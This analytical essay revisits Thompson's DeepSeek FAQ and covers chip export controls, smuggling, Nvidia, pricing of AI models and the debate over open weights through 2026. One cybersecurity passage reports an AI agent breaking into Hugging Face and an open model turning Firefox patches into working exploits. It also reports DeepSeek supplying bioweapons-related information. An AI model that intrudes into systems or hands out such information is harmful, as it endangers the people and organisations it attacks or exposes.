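Amodei wrote that the controls "were not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations. He credited its very talented engineers, and thought the company was not much shorter of chips than its American competitors, which had perhaps two or three times as many. The claim about chips depends on the reported 50,000, which he admitted he could not confirm. If the 2026 minutes are accurate, DeepSeek was much more constrained than he supposed, and Thompson's explanation becomes more plausible.

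We can't test what DeepSeek would have done in 2024 with all the H100s it wanted, so the next best evidence is what its people said about their own choices, some of it before the FAQ was published. In a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated and Thompson recommends in the FAQ, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the "bans on shipments of advanced chips". He also said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from "limited resources". But he traced multi-head latent attention to a young researcher's idea rather than to sanctions. The researcher had reviewed how attention mechanisms were evolving and thought of designing an alternative, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

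Liang gave another motive for efficiency. He estimated that China's best developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's leaders to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training and half to how well the Chinese developers used data. A company that far behind has good reason to work on efficiency even if it can buy any chip.

The best evidence for Thompson came out a few months after the FAQ. Zhao and colleagues describe a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, eight times as many as V3's cluster had. "Due to policy and regulatory constraints", they write, DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000. This supports Thompson's guess that DeepSeek would have used a larger cluster if it could. It also suggests that a shortage of chips held DeepSeek back at least as much as the speed of the links between them, though the FAQ is mostly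 about the links. It can't show that DeepSeek would have given up its methods if it had 16,384 chips, because it might have used the same methods to train a bigger model.

Thompson believed American companies had not spent much time on optimization because buying better Nvidia chips was easier. According to Amodei, however, every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less computation, and puts the savings into a smarter model. The gains are usually small but occasionally tenfold. Outsiders would then see enormous budgets and few published tricks, and could easily conclude that the companies were neglecting efficiency. Amodei was in a position to know, at least about Anthropic, and his account fits the early use of 8-bit training in American labs. A month after the FAQ, Thompson put his own view more mildly in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, writing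 that it was "reasonable to argue" that DeepSeek's efficiencies were a result of the ban.

### What the controls are for

Thompson is of two minds about whether the controls are good policy, which is a separate question from whether they made DeepSeek more inventive. He grants in the FAQ that chips are physical objects which the United States is "justified in keeping" from China, and that DeepSeek would do even better with more computing power. But in the long run he expects the controls to create competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment, two industries that America and its allies dominate. DeepSeek's methods would also help anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips. He dislikes the mindset behind the ban, which he sees as denying others past innovations when America should be producing new ones.

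Amodei replied that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He also thought DeepSeek's efficiency strengthened the case for controls. If companies put all their savings into better models, a more efficient method gets more out of each chip, so China loses more with each chip withheld.

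Amodei and Thompson both think more chips would have made DeepSeek stronger, but they disagree about timing. Amodei expected the decisive period to come within two years and thought that even a temporary lead might last, because AI systems could help build better ones. Thompson was thinking about how the chip industry would look much later. The rivals he worries about will come too late to matter much if powerful AI arrives before China can build a competitive chip industry, but if it takes longer, Amodei's lead may run out just as those rivals mature. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that the American strategy can succeed only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips. Export controls can slow China down on both fronts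 but not stop it.

In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Thompson went much further than he had in the FAQ and proposed ending the chip ban. He argued that Chinese companies should be able to buy Nvidia's best chips and that Huawei should be able to have TSMC make its designs in Taiwan. His main reason was the risk of war. He argued that the ban had made China less dependent on Taiwan's factories while America's AI industry depended on them completely, so China had less to lose from an invasion. A successful ban could also be dangerous, because China would have a reason to attack sooner if it saw America pulling ahead in military AI.

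Thompson combined this with a call to tighten the ban on chipmaking equipment, so that SMIC would fall behind and Chinese companies would have to buy from Taiwan. This is in tension with the FAQ, which had warned that controls would create Chinese competitors in that same industry. He acknowledged and accepted that risk, and described some of his proposals as distasteful, against his principles or "even downright dangerous".

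Within days, Thompson conceded that ending the ban "might be a mistake" and said he hoped people who wanted more curbs realized they could be wrong too. Both remarks appear in a one-line summary of a follow-up, "More Chip Curbs?", in a weekly roundup by his colleague Rangoola.

### The controls since 2025

In December 2025, the United States began to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. This went part of the way toward Thompson's proposal. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That is too few to test whether access to good American chips would weaken Huawei.

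Chinese companies have obtained many more chips in other ways. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company with close ties to China. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals are generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is based in China. US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them, though it later said it had identified "substantially" all. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

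The largest single figure in Grunewald's article comes from The Information, which cited two people who know Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. They said she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. If they are right, Amodei overestimated how hard it would be to hide billions of dollars' worth of chips, though 240,000 is still well short of the millions he wanted to deny China. He also said little about renting chips, which the controls mostly don't restrict. But rented chips stay outside China, so the United States could still cut off access by changing its rules.

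The Megaspeed case has also damaged the leading opponent of the controls. On 8 November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after he admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom the US government suspects of being a Chinese spy. He had spent years lobbying to sell more chips to China and insisting there was no evidence of smuggling. Thompson hopes Huang survives but thinks "his influence will never be the same", according to the summary of an update in the archive Stratechery's *China*. The summary calls Alice Huang a spy, which goes beyond what Grunewald reports. It does not indicate that the affair has changed Thompson's view of the controls.

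Thompson's prediction about Chinese rivals has come partly true, with DeepSeek's help. DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in the first half of 2026, and Huawei said its Ascend chips had been used for part of the training of the smaller one, V4-Flash, according to a Reuters report carried by The Daily Star as *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. The 2026 minutes describe close work with Huawei and DeepSeek's own programming language, which is meant to reduce its reliance on CUDA. This work threatens Nvidia much more directly than the PTX code that impressed Thompson.

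But Huawei has not yet replaced Nvidia. The South China Morning Post reported that China's most advanced models still depended on American chips for training when V4 came out. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro, the larger model, as for Flash, and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei could ship its new systems in volume. In the minutes, Liang attributes every difference between Chinese and American AI to computing power. He puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power. If he did say this, it is evidence both that the controls were hurting DeepSeek, as Amodei wanted, and that DeepSeek was getting a great deal out of its chips, as Thompson would have expected.

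By then, money was limiting DeepSeek as well as export rules. According to the minutes, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of the roughly $7 billion it had just raised on computing power. Huawei, also according to the minutes, was held back mainly by production capacity, more than by the quality of its chips or software. That supports the half of Thompson's February 2025 plan that called for stricter controls, because if Huawei can already design a competitive system but can't make enough of them, restrictions on chipmaking equipment matter more than he allowed in the FAQ.

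## Nvidia, cheap models and the case for openness

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on the day Thompson published the FAQ. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss on record, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Reuters put the loss at $593 billion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell about 3%. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that by mid-afternoon Broadcom, another chipmaker, was down more than 19%, and the electricity companies Constellation and Vistra were down 20% and more than 25%. Investors seem to have reasoned that if a good model needs little computing power, the world needs fewer chips and less electricity to run them.

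Thompson half agreed. He wrote that Nvidia "isn't going anywhere", but that its stock now faced uncertainty that investors had not priced in.

### The threats to Nvidia, and what protected it

Thompson saw two advantages that protected Nvidia from competitors. AI programmers mostly write for CUDA, which works only on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is far ahead at linking many chips so that they work as one huge chip. DeepSeek's optimizations had shown that there were ways to get a better model besides paying Nvidia more. Thompson thought similar effort might let companies run finished models on single chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, whose links between chips are worse, or on chips built only for inference.

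DeepSeek's work was weak evidence for this, since it relied on CUDA and on fast links between chips. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, far more than any single AMD chip could hold. The AMD idea made more sense for small models, such as those DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

On the other side, Thompson expected DeepSeek's methods to achieve even more on better chips. He also expected cheaper inference to increase usage, and pointed out that reasoning models get their results by using more computation. In its statement on the crash, Nvidia similarly said that inference "requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs". These points concern total demand for computing power. Nvidia's share of that demand depends on CUDA and the links between chips, so Nvidia could lose out to AMD even if usage soared.

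### When a price cut raises spending

The argument about usage is known as the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because steam power had become worth using for more things. Satya Nadella of Microsoft cited the paradox on social media late the night before the crash. Thompson thought Nadella was almost certainly addressing the stock market.

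Whether a price cut raises spending depends on how much more customers buy. Customers who buy 100 million tokens at $10 per million spend $1,000. If the price falls to $1 per million and they buy 500 million tokens, they spend $500. If they buy 2 billion, they spend $2,000. After a tenfold price cut, spending rises only if usage grows more than tenfold.

Demand for Nvidia's chips depends on how many tokens people use and how much computation each token takes. If tokens became ten times cheaper because each took a tenth of the computation, usage would have to grow tenfold to keep chip demand level. If the computation only halved and the sellers of AI models covered the rest of the price cut by accepting lower profits, usage would only have to double. Thompson expected OpenAI and Anthropic to lose much of their profit margin, so on his own assumptions the price cuts were less dangerous for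 Nvidia than for its customers.

Thompson's long-run argument was right, but he was wrong to doubt Nvidia's near-term growth. Demand grew quickly. Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended the day before the FAQ came out, and the company passed that figure in the first three quarters of the next. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion, up from about $2.9 trillion after the crash. By July 2026 Thompson was writing about a shortage of computing power that gave Nvidia "very large margins".

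This is not a clean test of the Jevons paradox, though, because models also became much better over the same period. Thompson credits a lot of the growth to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Customers might have bought more of the improved product even at the old prices.

### Are models commodities?

Thompson thought AI models were becoming commodities. Buyers of a commodity don't care who made it, so sellers have to compete on cost. When a company spends heavily on a leading model, its rivals can distill that model and catch up. Customers can then choose among several equally good models, so prices fall toward the cost of inference and the company that developed the original can't recover its investment. The profits go to whoever puts cheap models into products that people already use.

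Others made the same argument that day, including the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who said in Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic have "momentary advantages but haven't built durable moats".

Thompson based his list of winners and losers on this. He called Meta "the biggest winner of all", because AI could improve every part of its business and the cost of inference was a big obstacle. Amazon could rent out good open models without having to build one. Apple's computers, with up to 192 gigabytes of memory available to the graphics processor, could run models at home. (R1 itself would have fit only if compressed to about two bits per parameter.) OpenAI's ChatGPT was popular with consumers, and the company could live on subscriptions and advertising. Anthropic was "probably the biggest loser of the weekend". Few people outside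 San Francisco used its chatbot, Claude, and it relied on selling model access to developers, the business Thompson thought most exposed to price competition.

Thompson's forecast for Anthropic has been badly wrong so far. The company went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, and its first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Investors expect Anthropic to earn a great deal from the business Thompson had written off. DeepSeek's place at the top of the App Store, which he had cited against Claude, also proved a poor guide. Later in 2025, SemiAnalysis found that traffic to DeepSeek's website had fallen since R1's release while its main competitors grew, though the figures miss much of DeepSeek's use in China.

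Meta did not do as well as Thompson expected. Within months, he was describing a "five alarm fire" at the company in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, after its Llama 4 model disappointed and Mark Zuckerberg began spending lavishly to hire researchers. Thompson's forecast was mainly about Meta using cheap AI in its own products, so a bad model doesn't refute it. But he had called Meta the biggest winner and Anthropic the biggest loser, and did not foresee that Meta would be selling computing capacity to Anthropic by July 2026.

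### What Thompson thinks now

Thompson revised the argument in July 2026, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. He was responding to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It came close to the best American models and alarmed investors much as R1 had, but this time he told readers to calm down.

In January 2025 Thompson wrote about "a world of zero-cost inference", and he described his follow-up to the FAQ as discussing "the possibility of zero marginal cost AI". In 2026 he wrote that "marginal costs are back in a big way". Downloading a model saves the cost of developing it, but every answer still uses chips and electricity. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a cheaper answer. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's Sol, so its output was more expensive if it needed more than twice as many tokens to reach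 the same answer. Thompson cited reports that it used significantly more tokens.

He uses an example to show why the lowest-cost producer does very well in a commodity market. Three suppliers can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 per unit. If buyers want 25 units at $20, every unit sells for $20. The first supplier earns $10 a unit and the second earns $5. The third sells only five units, at no profit, and eventually goes bankrupt because it can't cover its fixed costs.

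The example assumes that the three suppliers can meet demand. If buyers wanted 40 units at $20, the suppliers could not provide them all, and the price would rise until some buyers gave up. At $30, even the worst supplier would make a $10 profit on each unit. Thompson thinks computing power is similarly scarce in the AI market, so Anthropic can pay a high price for chips and charge its customers even more.

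He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to do well even after the shortage ends, because he thinks they probably have among the lowest costs for a given quality of answer. He still believes the producer with the lowest costs wins in a commodity market, but the FAQ identified DeepSeek as that producer. He gives prices and reasons why the leading companies should be efficient, but no cost figures for either side. He also says customers do not yet treat models as interchangeable, because they specifically want Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

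Amodei had said something similar in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He estimated that 80% to 90% of a rival model's competitive importance came from how strong it was, and called the availability of its weights "mostly" a red herring. Someone still has to run an open model on a cloud service, and the service takes a profit margin too. Amodei had an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's later success fits his account better than the FAQ's.

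Customers pay extra for closed models even though open models are close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each open model's weights came out with the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. R1 was 130 days behind on release. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

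Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it performs in use.

There are signs of the price competition that Thompson predicted. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Three months earlier, Thompson had quoted $5 and $30 for Sol. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored slightly higher than Kimi, cost twice as much as either, so a developer with a lead of a few months has so far been able to charge much more.

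### The case for open weights

The FAQ's argument for openness begins with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first, saying people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. Thompson found this arrogant and, above all, futile, because six years later anyone could download a far better model. But in the statement he quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that others could reproduce its work and said it wanted to give researchers more time to discuss the risks. It released the full model nine months later. Thompson treats the decision as an attempt at permanent control, which OpenAI had not claimed it could achieve.

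His other target is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which he calls OpenAI's "greatest crime". He argues that regulation protects established companies from competitors, and he found it suspicious that the early leaders in AI were the ones raising the alarm in Washington while they kept building it. He wrote that DeepSeek had just "obliterated" this government-enforced moat.

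The order gave established AI companies little protection from competition. It mainly required developers to report safety tests and other details to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. V3 took 20 to 30 times fewer, so an American company could have trained and released the same model without filing a report. Thompson also doesn't mention that President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out and a week before the FAQ.

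Thompson is more convincing when he explains why DeepSeek gives its models away. Liang had said that any advantage from secrecy is temporary, and that DeepSeek's real asset is a team that keeps learning. DeepSeek gives up little by publishing and attracts researchers, who like to see others build on their work. Thompson adds the commercial argument that if models are commodities, a company with low costs can publish its weights and still have an advantage.

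Moonshot has a more practical reason to release its model's weights. It ran out of computing power and had to stop taking subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Krywko (2026) writes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could. Thompson thinks the Chinese government also has a motive, since free AI makes the robots and other physical goods that China sells more valuable.

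These motives may not last. Amodei predicted that companies that start with open weights would often stop once they needed to make a profit. Alibaba did stop releasing the weights of its best models in early 2026, though it promised in July to start again. Liang told his interviewer that DeepSeek would not close its models, but the company has since taken money from outside investors, who may want to influence that decision.

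### What cannot be recalled

The main objection to open weights is that a developer can't take them back. A company that runs its own model can fix a flaw, block a user or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using them and train away the model's refusals.

Amodei raised a related concern about DeepSeek in the ChinaTalk interview. Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks against giving out such information. He didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but said they might become so later that year or the next. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, did not give the scores in the interview. He considered weak models harmless either way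 but did not want China to get a very powerful one through theft or release, so he was not arguing against open weights as such.

Thompson answered in the FAQ that "there is no stopping this train", and that many AIs are better than "an unaccountable board ruling all of us". This addresses the danger that a few people will control AI, but not that a criminal will misuse it. Amodei doubted that it addressed even the first danger, arguing that a citizen of a dictatorship who had a model on a flash drive would still face a government with far more computers.

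By 2026 the argument had moved to cybersecurity, where open models were useful to both attackers and defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the safeguards on American models kept its security team from using them to investigate. The team used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to go through more than 17,000 log entries. Thompson takes this as proof that defenders need powerful models with fewer restrictions. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM 5.2, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders have to get their fixes to every user, while an attacker needs only some who haven't updated, so the two don't have equal chances even with access to the same model.

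### The new rules

The FAQ urged America to stop "campaigning for regulations". The Trump administration largely followed that line for about a year and a half, until the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model changed minds in Washington. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary system for the government to test powerful models before release. But days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It gave the order in a private letter three days after the model's release. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it took the model offline for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

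The government could do this only because Anthropic had kept the weights, and it could not have withdrawn R1 by letter, since DeepSeek had released that model's weights. Schneider's guest Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said he did not see how an administration that took this approach could permit an open model as capable as Mythos. He guessed that open models would reach that level in about eight months. No ban has followed, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

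In an order dated 24 July and published in October, DHS told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order exempts national security systems but covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems to include American software built on the downloaded weights. China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and demanded its withdrawal.

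On 16 October 2026, China proposed tightening its own rules with export controls on 23 AI technologies, open for public comment until 15 November. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the thresholds for large models, based on a post by an account linked to Chinese state television: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. The training threshold is the same number as in Biden's order. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold.

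The draft would still leave Chinese companies a lot of freedom. It does not cover access through apps and websites or already public technology, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek has already registered and received permission to release models openly and abroad, the state-linked account said. But because it now needs permission, whether DeepSeek stays open, as Liang promised, no longer depends only on him.

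In July 2026 Thompson instead called for a US law that would make it explicitly legal to train models on collected data and would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. He argues that American developers of open models obey those terms, while Chinese developers ignore them and build better models. The Americans then learn from the Chinese models and so distill Claude and ChatGPT indirectly, and he would rather let them do it directly.

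This would legalize what he had called "free-riding" in the FAQ, where he agreed that distillation was terrible for the companies that make the best models. He now thinks those companies can afford it, because they have low costs and customers who want the newest model. That is true while computing power is scarce and they can charge high prices. If prices fall once chips are plentiful, the law would make it harder for them to pay for the next model, which others could also distill.
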